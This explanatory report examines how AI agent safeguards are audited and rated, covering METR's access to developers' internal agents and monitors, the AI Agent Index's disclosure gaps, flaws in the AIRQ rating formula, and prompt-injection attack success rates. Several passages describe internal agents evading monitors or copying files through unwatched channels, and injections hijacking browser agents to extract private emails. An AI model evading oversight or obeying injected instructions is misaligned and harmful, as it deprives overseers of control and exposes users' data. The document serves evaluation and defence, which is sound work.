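At the federal level, several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord does not give these auditors or evaluators a legal right of access.

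### What a demanding audit would involve

Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors can use into four kinds. The first column below is theirs, and the other two apply these kinds to one control, a system that monitors a developer's internal agents.

| Kind of information | What the auditor could request | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The monitoring policy and the names of those who may stop an agent | Someone is responsible for the control |
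| Procedural | The monitor's design and the rules for handling alerts | The design covers the known risks |
| Operational | Past alerts, incident records and interviews with the staff on duty | People responded to earlier alerts |
| Technical | Logs, code and a chance to run an agent under the monitor | The monitor sees what agents do, and how many planted violations it misses |

An Illinois auditor could probably finish the compliance check with the first three rows. To test the monitor adversarially, the auditor needs the fourth.

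Gomez and colleagues treat a monitor like this as a "system-level" control, distinct from the model's own behaviour and the company's chain of command. Auditors can check whether its logs capture the relevant activity while it is in live operation. Their findings stay valid longer than the results of model tests, and most of the work is separate from the steps that lead directly to a release, so it rarely has to delay one.

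METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal that the non-profit published on 14 October 2026, starts from three questions about AI that developers use internally:

1. What do the developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and could training be hiding evidence of worse behaviour?
2. Could its internal agents get away with serious harm without anyone catching them?
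3. How much is AI speeding up the development of more capable AI?

A compliance audit alone cannot answer the second question, because a company may have followed its monitoring policy exactly while an agent could still copy files through a channel that nobody watches. An evaluator also has to know what the agents can do and then look for ways past the monitor.

METR has worked with very different levels of access. In October 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, readers of such a review learn whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but not whether outsiders could get past its safeguards.

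For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also shared the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

METR's staff have also attacked safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. In both cases, a document review could well have confirmed that the controls existed, but the weaknesses became known because the testers were allowed to look for them.

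Since October 2026, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

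That last right would improve the Illinois Act, which requires the developer to justify its redactions but doesn't expressly let the auditor dispute them in public. But Illinois makes the audit a legal duty, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR and could presumably stop.

### Cost and independence

The expense of audits this deep looks small for companies of this size. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to study how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. If each of those 44 person-weeks cost 10,000 dollars, the total would be 440,000 dollars, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers. That amount would be unreasonable for a shop with one refund agent, which is a good reason to restrict such audits to a few companies.

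Deciding who pays for the audits is a harder problem. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that evaluators need a viable business model. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, but donors may not want to fund inspections of rich companies indefinitely.

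Illinois lets developers pay their auditors but forbids them to make the payment depend on the result. It also bars either side from having a "financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the term. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The Illinois rule might exclude Accenture if "financial interest" is read broadly, but might not if it covers only shareholdings.

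### Secrets and scarce auditors

Developers have to keep attack methods from future attackers, and they also have to consider that auditors can lose data. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by giving different auditors different levels of access, using secure rooms that data can't leave, and making access expire. These measures protect the evidence during the audit, but they don't determine how much the public may read afterwards. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of its research speed because that evidence could have helped competitors. Outsiders then had to take the conclusion largely on trust. Totals from attack tests on a safeguard should be easier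 to publish.

Secrecy also affects what employees tell auditors. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be slower to tell an auditor that a control doesn't work.

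Auditors are in short supply. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Governments can't easily make up the shortfall. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

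But there are few very large developers. If ten companies each needed 44 person-weeks a year, about ten full-time specialists could do the work. Gomez and colleagues think the skills of ordinary security auditors transfer well to logging, access controls and incident response, so those auditors could take over that part and let the specialists concentrate on how the models behave.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers also don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

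She is probably right about broad claims such as "this model is safe to use internally". An auditor who certified that in 2028 would be guessing. Narrower claims are easier to check. If a developer states that its monitor catches agents that copy files to an outside server, testers can try fifty ways of copying files and count how many the monitor misses, even without a general theory of loss of control. If the monitor catches all fifty, the result covers only those methods, and a more capable model may find another.

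## What developers publish and deployers report about agent controls

From 2028, Illinois will require a few very large developers to publish at least a redacted audit report. For most other agents, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed this public information for 30 prominent agents and found that developers share far more about what their agents can do than about how anyone tested the controls.

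The researchers, from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, started with 95 candidates. They kept agents that were open to the public, worked with little supervision and could handle many kinds of task. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through a company valuation of at least a billion dollars. The final list has 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents that click and type on web pages for the user, and 13 enterprise platforms, most of which let companies build their own agents. A ready-made refund agent would be too specialised for the Index, but the list includes platforms a retailer could use to build one, such as Salesforce Agentforce and HubSpot Breeze.

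For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public information up to 31 December 2025. They opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft entries. 23 percent replied, and 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

"None found" in a field means the researchers found no public information. They wrote "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent.

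### The eight safety fields

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty. The empty share was 66 percent for enterprise platforms, 60 percent for browser agents, and 44 percent for chat assistants.

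| What the public record contains | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A company-wide AI safety framework | 15 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Some information on third-party testing | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card (the developer's report on its safety tests) for the agent itself | 4 |

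The total of 135 empty fields slightly overstates how much information is missing, because it counts an empty incident field even if no incident has occurred. About 22 of the 135 are incident fields. Without the incident column, the share of empty fields falls from 56 to 54 percent, so the main finding still holds. But the column distorts comparisons between agents, because an agent with no incidents can fill at most seven of the eight fields. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is the only one with all eight filled, partly because its entry lists an espionage campaign.

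The counts also depend on how the researchers classified unclear entries. The paper's text lists 25 agents without internal safety results, while one of its charts shows 21. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350, but the paper gives 227. These differences don't change the overall pattern, but a gap of one or two agents between categories isn't strong evidence of a real difference.

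The compliance row differs from the others. Twenty-five agents come with at least one such standard, yet no more than seven have any information on record about outside tests of the agent. These figures don't conflict, because standards such as SOC 2 mostly certify a company's processes. Staufer and colleagues see a weak form of "safety washing" in the wider pattern, in which companies publish high-level frameworks but withhold the evidence needed to judge the risk. The compliance standards may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that corporate buyers routinely ask for a SOC 2 report and probably few ask how many attacks on the agent succeeded.

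Stop controls look better, but four products (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. The Index establishes that the other 20 have a documented stop control, which counts as a recorded control, but it doesn't cover how long the agents take to stop. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who has to shut down order tracking and delivery queries to stop a faulty refund agent will probably hesitate while the agent keeps issuing refunds.

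### Outside tests: three agents or seven?

Staufer and colleagues found no third-party testing information for 23 of 30 agents, which implies that the other seven have some. But in the next sentence they count only three agents with documented third-party testing: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They don't account for the other four.

The likely answer is that a field can contain something without containing a test that the researchers were willing to count. Three agents outside the group of three fit this explanation:

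- The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists evaluations and red teaming by SecureBio, all on biological risks.
- Claude Code's entry cites a red-teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, but the results come from the system card of the underlying model.
- HubSpot had the company Packetlabs run a penetration test of Breeze, but according to the paper it published neither the method nor the results.

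So seven is best read as the number of agents with any mention of outside testing, and three as a stricter count. The stricter count is also inconsistent. It includes ChatGPT, but the tests listed in the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry, by SecureBio, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR, were of GPT-5, the underlying model. It leaves out ChatGPT Agent, which has an outside test under its own name. A buyer can't learn from either number how many complete agents outsiders have tried to defeat.

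### Why a model test is not an agent test

The researchers tried to exclude tests of the model alone because much of what makes an agent dangerous comes from its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. Testing the refund agent's model alone means sending it text and reading the replies. That test includes neither the refund tool nor the agent's memory, so it can't reveal that the tool will pay three refunds on one sofa, or whether a sentence stored from Monday's email changes a decision on Thursday.

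A bad result in a model test doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe either, since a gullible model behind a hard daily cap may lose very little money. Model tests are still useful because a weakness in a model is likely to affect every agent built on it. Almost all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so testers can learn something about many products by attacking a few models, though they still have to attack the products too.

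It is often unclear who should test an agent. OpenAI controls both ChatGPT Agent's model and the software around it, but HubSpot runs a platform on top of other companies' models, and its customers configure the agents. HubSpot can't foresee every configuration, and its customers can't inspect the model. In such cases, the complete agent first exists at the customer's company, so that may be the only place where anyone can test it.

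### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues examined ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's browser agent Comet and HubSpot Breeze in more detail. The table describes them as of the end of 2025, based on their paper and the AI Agent Index entries for ChatGPT Agent and Comet.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI | None found | Works mainly inside HubSpot's own databases and tools |
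| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | "Not applicable" | On by default, but agents started by a trigger can run without it |
| Stop control | At any time | At any time | None documented |
| Outside tests | SecureBio, on biological risks | None found | Penetration test, results not published |
| Compliance standards | Probably the same as ChatGPT's, which include SOC 2 | SOC 2, GDPR, PCI | SOC 2, GDPR, HIPAA |

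A buyer who looked only at the last row would find little to choose between them.

**ChatGPT Agent** has the fullest public record, including failures. VentureBeat, drawing on OpenAI's system card, reports that 16 security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to attack the agent and found seven universal exploits. Testers also submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The outside testing was narrower. SecureBio's work concerned biological misuse, so it doesn't show whether a malicious web page could get the agent to buy something.

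Even this Index entry omits some testing. OpenAI writes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also red-teamed safeguards in ChatGPT Agent, again against biological misuse.

**Comet** combines high autonomy with very little published evidence, but its record has been changing. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, describes an update that lets users require Comet to ask permission before it logs in or completes a purchase. "Not applicable" therefore no longer describes Comet's approvals. The announcement alone is enough to make the new approval step a recorded control.

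Perplexity has published a test of BrowseSafe, a filter that is one layer of Comet's defenses. The filter detects 91 percent of prompt injections, according to The Decoder. If an attacker tried ten different attacks and each had an independent 9 percent chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one got through would be about 61 percent. The agent might still ignore the injected instruction or ask the user before acting on it, so only a test of Comet as a whole would show how often attacks succeed.

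Comet seems to have undergone such a test. *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI, refers to a pre-launch audit in which four injection techniques hijacked the agent and extracted private emails. The right finding for Comet's defences at that time is therefore "tested and failed", whereas the Index could only put "None found". Buyers would want to know whether Perplexity fixed all four weaknesses before release and whether the auditors retested them.

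**HubSpot** publishes a lot about Breeze, mostly about which controls exist. Its trust page, HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, covers 14 agents, from customer service to sales research, and maps each agent's security controls to three public frameworks. The controls that HubSpot's *Content Generation* page lists for the customer service agent include that the model provider retains no data and that no customer data is used to train third-party models. These promises are useful for privacy, but they don't affect whether a customer can talk the agent into doing something it shouldn't.

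Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* also casts doubt on how well Breeze is contained. Staufer and colleagues wrote that Breeze's focus on internal databases creates "a natural sandbox". But Adversa AI describes agents that can browse the web and connect to outside services such as Notion and Zapier, and a sales agent that emails prospects on its own once an administrator has set it up. Adversa AI likewise found no documented way to stop a single running agent, so that gap remains. The models have changed, however. The Index lists only OpenAI's, while Adversa AI also names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so any tests on the earlier models would need repeating.

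The two sources disagree about HubSpot's penetration test. The paper says that HubSpot provided no results. Adversa AI, citing HubSpot's model documentation and the Index's own entry on Breeze, states that Packetlabs rated the overall risk low but found that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. A HubSpot customer could settle the matter by asking for the report.

### What deploying organisations say

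Companies that deploy agents could fill some of these gaps, since they see the finished agent with its real permissions, but much of what they report is about use. In a survey of 1,993 companies that the consultancy McKinsey ran in June and July 2025, 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. McKinsey earns money from advising companies on AI, and Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The figure also doesn't show how many of these companies have tested their agents' stop buttons.

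Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* lists four questions the company asks about each proposed internal use of an agent, beginning with what untrusted content the agent takes in. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email. For the refund agent, that would be every customer message. A company with two hundred agents could ask this question about each one in a day or two to find those that need the most attention. The question assesses exposure, so a separate test still has to establish whether the email filter works.

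OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, says that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't by itself establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there. Security teams therefore have to verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within bounds. This advice is sound, but it comes from a company that sells agents and isn't evidence that its customers follow it.

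A survey or a supervisor that wants to know whether deployers test their controls has to ask about the tests. For shutdown, permissions and isolation, the questions could look like this:

| Control | Do you have it? | Does it work normally? | Has anyone tried to defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Can staff stop the agent? | When did someone last stop it, and how long did it take? | Did a tester try to keep payments going after the stop? |
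| Permissions | Does the agent have only the access it needs? | Did the system block a forbidden action in a trial? | Did a tester look for another route to the same action? |
| Isolation | Does the agent run in a sandbox? | Did the sandbox block a connection that it should block? | Did a tester try to get out, and how many times? |

The choice of which column to report can change a survey's headline. Suppose that 80 percent of companies have a stop button for their agents and a quarter of those have tested it in the past year. A company that sells agents can truthfully report that 80 percent of deployers can stop theirs. One that sells shutdown software can report that 80 percent have not tested a stop button in the past year, which includes the 20 percent that have none. A reader therefore needs to know the exact wording, sample and sponsor of each survey before comparing them.

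Even a well-worded question can get a wrong answer if the person answering does not know current practice. A head of security may believe that the engineers test the sandbox every quarter when they stopped after a reorganisation. Supervisors who can demand documents can avoid this problem by asking for the record of the latest test, with its date, the tester's name and the result.

### What silence proves

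Staufer and colleagues report finding no published results for 25 of the 30 agents, but developers may have tested some of those agents internally. The count measures disclosure, so it would be 25 whether developers had tested all 30 agents or only the five with published results.

The Index missed or could not have included some tests, such as the pre-launch audit of Comet and the British government's work on ChatGPT Agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports two penetration tests that its authors carried out on proprietary agents in 2025 and later made public.

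A company's silence about test results is still some evidence that it has no good ones, since it would have a commercial reason to publish them. The researchers also sent each company a draft that clearly showed the empty fields, and a company with a strong test report could have pointed to it in a short email. But most companies didn't reply, perhaps because the message never reached anyone who knew about the tests, so their failure to correct an entry is weak evidence about any particular agent.

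Buyers may also unfairly penalize developers that disclose failures. The published record contains seven universal exploits against OpenAI's agent and none against the agent of a developer that publishes nothing. If buyers take the longer list to mean a worse product, every developer has a reason not to publish. Staufer and colleagues suggest that structured reporting requirements may be needed because voluntary reporting has fallen short. A common requirement would reduce this penalty because all developers would have to disclose their failures.

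For the retailer choosing a platform for its refund agent, "None found" is a reason to ask the vendor for its test reports, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The vendor may have spent months testing its agent against attacks without publishing the results.

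## The AI Risk Quadrant, a rating that separates claims from proof

The AI Agent Index counted what developers publish about the safety of their agents. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) turns similar public information into scores that a buyer can compare. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rates 100 agents in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and agents that talk to customers.

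AIRQ rates each agent in its default configuration, using vendors' documentation, published vulnerabilities and outside research, without attacking the agents. The project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that AIRQ is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit. SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* could easily lead readers to think it is.

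Adversa AI led the project. The company sells attack tests and runtime security for AI agents, according to its press release *AIRQ* (2026), so it gains if buyers believe that agents come with weak defenses. But the scoring rules are public, and Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* lists people from Cisco, CrowdStrike and the US standards agency NIST. Anyone can submit a correction with evidence, so outsiders can at least challenge a biased score.

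AI systems collect the evidence, calculate the scores and check them. People then review flagged results and approve the final list. Adversa AI concedes that two raters could reach different scores for the same agent. It also thinks the ratings need updating at least quarterly to stay accurate. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes the June report as the second-quarter edition, but no later edition seems to have appeared by autumn 2026.

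### Five defence factors

Each agent gets three scores. Attack surface (A) is how easily an outsider could compromise the agent. It and blast radius (B) both run from 1 to 10. Defence (D, from 0 to 15) is the sum of five factors worth up to 3 points each:

| Factor | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrails | All content reaches the agent unchecked | Several layers of checks, with instructions kept apart from other content |
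| Execution isolation | The agent runs with the user's full privileges | A sandbox in the operating system, with restricted files and network access |
| Action controls | No approval steps or permissions | Detailed permissions that block everything not expressly allowed |
| Output guardrails | Nothing checks what leaves the agent | Several layers of checks on outgoing content |
| Monitoring | No log | A full log, detection of unusual behaviour, automatic response and a compliance certificate |

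The quality of the evidence limits how many points a factor can earn:

| Best evidence for the control | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Published research that tested it, or code that anyone can inspect, with certificates such as AIUC-1 as support | 3 |
| The vendor's technical documentation | 2 |
| An inference from the agent's design | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Adversa AI writes in *The AI risk quadrant for agents* that AIRQ rates the evidence for a control as well as the vendor's claim, so that marketing alone doesn't earn the same credit as a test. The caps do limit the score for a bare marketing claim. But a vendor with good technical documentation for all five factors could earn 2 points for each, or 10 in total, even if no outsider had tested the controls. Adversa AI counts 7 points as adequate defence and puts 9 or more in its best band, so an agent could reach that band on documentation alone.

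Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks*, a profile of Anthropic's chat assistant, gives Claude 2 points for isolation because a documented sandbox restricts where its code can connect. Adversa AI also reports that a configuration bug silently reversed this restriction for months before Anthropic fixed it. A rater who relied on the documentation during those months could have awarded the same 2 points.

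The caps still give vendors a good reason to publish their tests, since they can't get the third point for private results. But the caps make D measure openness as well as the strength of the controls, so an agent with 5 points may have weak controls or strong ones that its vendor keeps secret.

### Approval steps that users can switch off

Adversa AI separately caps an agent's score for action controls at 1 point if a user can turn off approval in a single step, however detailed the agent's permissions are. The same cap applies if clicking "always allow" permanently exempts a type of command. According to Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, Anthropic's coding agent asks for permission by default but gets only 1 point because one command-line option disables every approval check for the session.

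This rule is sensible because people get tired of approving things. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. NVIDIA also advises that approving an action once and then letting it run many times is not an adequate control.

But the rule is crude. A company's administrators can block the bypass option in Claude Code for all employees, but the published score doesn't count this because it describes the default configuration. An approval step that nobody can switch off may earn full points even if the reviewers approve everything.

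Neelou and colleagues point out that the agent often controls what the reviewer sees, another weakness that the five factors don't measure. Suppose a customer tricks the refund agent into accepting a false claim that a sofa arrived broken. If the agent then writes the summary for the employee who must approve the 900-euro refund, the summary will describe a broken sofa. The employee can read it carefully and still make the wrong decision. For irreversible financial actions, Neelou and colleagues recommend approval by two separate people, though this helps little if both read the same summary.

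### A formula that can favour the more dangerous agent

AIRQ combines the three scores into one, where higher is better:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7. For an agent with A = 6 and B = 7, raising D from 5 to 9 lifts the score from 5.9 to 8.1.

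Multiplying by B is a problem because it makes the score rise with the damage an agent could do. If A is 5 and D is 0, the score is half of B. An agent with no defences and the maximum blast radius of 10 then scores 5.0, which is "low risk" in AIRQ's bands. An equally undefended agent with a blast radius of 2 scores 1.0, which is "critical".

The problem also affects real agents. The table's figures come from the Claude and Claude Code profiles and from Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* and *Claude Cowork Agent Security Risks*. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work.

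| Agent | A | B | D | AIRQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.96 | 6.75 | 3 | 4.38 |
| OpenClaw | 8.58 | 9.25 | 1 | 4.24 |
| Claude Cowork | 5.64 | 6.75 | 2 | 4.19 |
| Claude | 4.8 | 3 | 7 | 3.00 |

OpenClaw is easier to compromise than Claude, could do three times as much damage on AIRQ's scale and has a seventh of the defence points, yet its overall score is better. It also scores better overall than Claude Cowork, despite being worse on all three measures. The risk labels are also inconsistent. OpenClaw's 4.24 is "High" risk at the top of its profile and in the "critical band" further down, but the methodology's table would put it at "medium".

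Adversa AI says the score measures "AI Risk Appetite", or how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. Adversa AI deliberately marks down agents that can do little, even if they are well defended. This approach has some merit, because a pure risk score would put an agent that does nothing at the top, and a company that needs a coding agent has to accept one that can run code.

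However, blast radius is a poor measure of usefulness. An agent that can read every password on a laptop has a larger blast radius than one that can't, but it doesn't necessarily write better code. The formula also contradicts Adversa AI's claim that the score penalises capability without matching defence. A larger blast radius raises the score even when D is 0, and only a larger attack surface lowers it.

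Applying the published rules to some simple changes gives odd results:

| Change | Effect on safety | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox is on by default | Safer | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| The refund agent gets a command shell it doesn't need | Less safe | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Researchers publish a serious flaw in a well-defended agent | Worse news for buyers | 8.09 | 8.14 |

In the first row, the sandbox would limit the agent to its project folder and approved websites. On a plausible reading of the scoring rules, blast radius (B) would fall from 6.75 to about 4.9 and defence (D) would rise from 3 to 5. The change in B would worsen the score more than the change in D would improve it, so the overall score would get worse, even though Neelou and colleagues recommend that buyers insist on this control.

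The second row assumes that the refund agent has 7 defence points. The agent runs no code and has no access to files or infrastructure, so its blast radius is about 2.0, and AIRQ would label it "critical". Adding a shell, which would let the agent run any program with the user's privileges, would raise the blast radius to 3.5 but improve the label to "high". Neither label reflects the 500,000 euros that the agent could lose in a day.

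The last row follows from how Adversa AI treats published attacks. A serious vulnerability can add as many as 2 points to one of the ten attack-surface factors. For an agent with A = 6, B = 7 and D = 9, a flaw in its use of tools would raise A to 6.6. A higher A means a higher score for agents with more than 7 defence points, so the flaw would raise this agent's score. A careful rater might also lower D, which would correct the result, but the formula doesn't require it.

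A buyer can avoid these problems by ignoring the combined score. The retailer could first decide what its agent must be able to do. Among the products that can do it, the retailer should prefer those with a small blast radius and then compare the five defence factors one by one.

### What "83 percent unverified" means

Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17 percent of the defence credits they assigned, and concluded that 83 percent of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. Neelou told Help Net Security that independent verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. A defence that an outside firm had tested would therefore still fall in the 83 percent if the vendor kept the report private.

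The figure therefore doesn't mean that 83 percent of defences are untested, or that they don't work. It also leaves out missing controls, because they earn no credits. The press release goes further than the data when it says these claims "cannot be independently verified", because a large customer could ask for the private report or hire its own testers.

The 17 percent doesn't guarantee that the controls are strong either. Public code counts as evidence even if nobody has tried to defeat the control. A published vulnerability that shows how to bypass the control also counts, so some of the best-documented controls may be ones that failed.

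According to Neelou and colleagues, the controls that do most to limit the damage an agent can cause, such as isolation, are the hardest to verify. But Adversa AI writes in its methodology that raters have high confidence in isolation scores, because they can often check an agent's architecture, and low confidence in scores for input and output guardrails. Both could be true if isolation is easy to check in open-source agents and most vendors reveal little about their own agents. Without separate figures for each factor, readers can't tell whether isolation is the hardest to verify.

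### Good logs and weak barriers

Neelou and colleagues report that 37 percent of the agents do well on logging but poorly on the four factors that prevent or limit harm. For 38 percent, an irreversible action would finish before any monitoring could plausibly respond. The refund agent has the same weakness, because the alert goes out only after 10,000 euros are gone.

The 37 percent partly reflects how Adversa AI scores monitoring. Full marks require a certificate such as SOC 2, so an established company may score higher because it has one. When Neelou and colleagues excluded monitoring, they found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and the agent's other defences. At least on AIRQ's scores, a buyer can therefore infer very little from a vendor's SOC 2 certificate about whether the agent has a sandbox.

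The most widely quoted finding is that only 11 percent of agents combine a large attack surface with strong defences. AIRQ draws the lines at A = 5 and D = 7:

| | Defence below 7 | Defence of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface of 5 or more | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Of the agents rated, 44 percent score at least 7 points for defence. Help Net Security's headline counts only 11 percent as passing a security bar, which leaves out the 33 percent that meet the same defence threshold and are harder to attack. Some infrastructure agents fall outside the 11 percent only because their attack surface score is 4.8 instead of 5. The defence threshold isn't high, since 7 points is less than half the maximum.

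About 67 percent of the agents with a small attack surface have adequate defences (33 of 49), compared with about 22 percent of those with a large one (11 of 51). Coding agents and agents that control a whole computer do worst. Neelou and colleagues think one reason is that employees often install these agents themselves, without the checks a company runs when it buys software. Work assistants built into office suites often inherit access rules and logs from the software around them.

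Neelou and colleagues find that, in the class that includes customer-service agents, customers often build insecure agents on secure platforms. Such an agent may issue refunds through a shared company account with no check on each payment. The researchers recommend scoring every platform twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up. The retailer would have to do the second scoring itself.

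The report also finds that 98 percent of agents have what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders and a way to send information out. The press release cites this figure as the share of agents that "ship critically vulnerable out of the box". But the figure includes every agent with these three features, whatever defences it has, so it shows how many agents need protection against prompt injection, not how many an attacker could hijack.

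### Does a sandbox cut risk 2.6-fold?

Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to require "documented and tested sandboxing" because, among agents that use tools, it cuts the remaining risk by a factor of roughly 2.6, or about 62 percent. Isolation in the cloud or in a container (a sealed-off package for running software) cuts it by a factor of about 6, or about 83 percent.

AIRQ ran no attacks, so these can't be measurements of how often attacks succeed. Neelou and colleagues compared scores, and the scoring rules guarantee that a sandboxed agent looks safer. Isolation is one of the five defence factors, so it raises D. It also lowers B, because an agent confined to one folder and a few websites gets fewer points for code execution, file access and network access.

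The Claude Code example shows how large this effect can be. Neither the report nor the methodology defines the remaining risk, but suppose it is blast radius divided by defence. It would then fall from 2.25 (6.75 / 3) with the sandbox off to about 0.98 (4.9 / 5) with it on, a 2.3-fold drop that comes purely from the scoring. Adversa AI may use a different calculation, but any formula that combines blast radius and defence would have the same problem.

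The claim that tool execution explains 76 percent of the variation in blast radius is similarly circular. Running code and reaching files and networks make up 55 percent of the blast-radius score, so agents that can do these things will score higher.

Sandboxes may well reduce risk by more than 2.6 times, since an agent can't delete files it can't reach. To measure the benefit, testers would have to run the same attacks on the same agent with its sandbox on and off, then compare how often the attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Neelou and colleagues seem to agree that controls should be tested. They tell buyers to ask for test results showing that a control blocks attacks, and they plan to give such evidence more weight in later editions.

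## Attack tests on agents and their safeguards

Adversa AI scored the safeguards of 100 agents without attacking any of them. Other researchers have attacked agents in simulated workplaces and published the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on the agent, who attacked it, how many tries they had and which safeguards were on. The same agent can have a rate of 11 percent in one test and 81 percent in another.

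### Fixed attacks and attacks made for the target

Those two figures come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent doing an ordinary office task finds a hostile instruction in the data it reads. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

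The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on the test tasks, so the weakness was evidently in the agent itself and not specific to the tasks used to develop the attacks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank.

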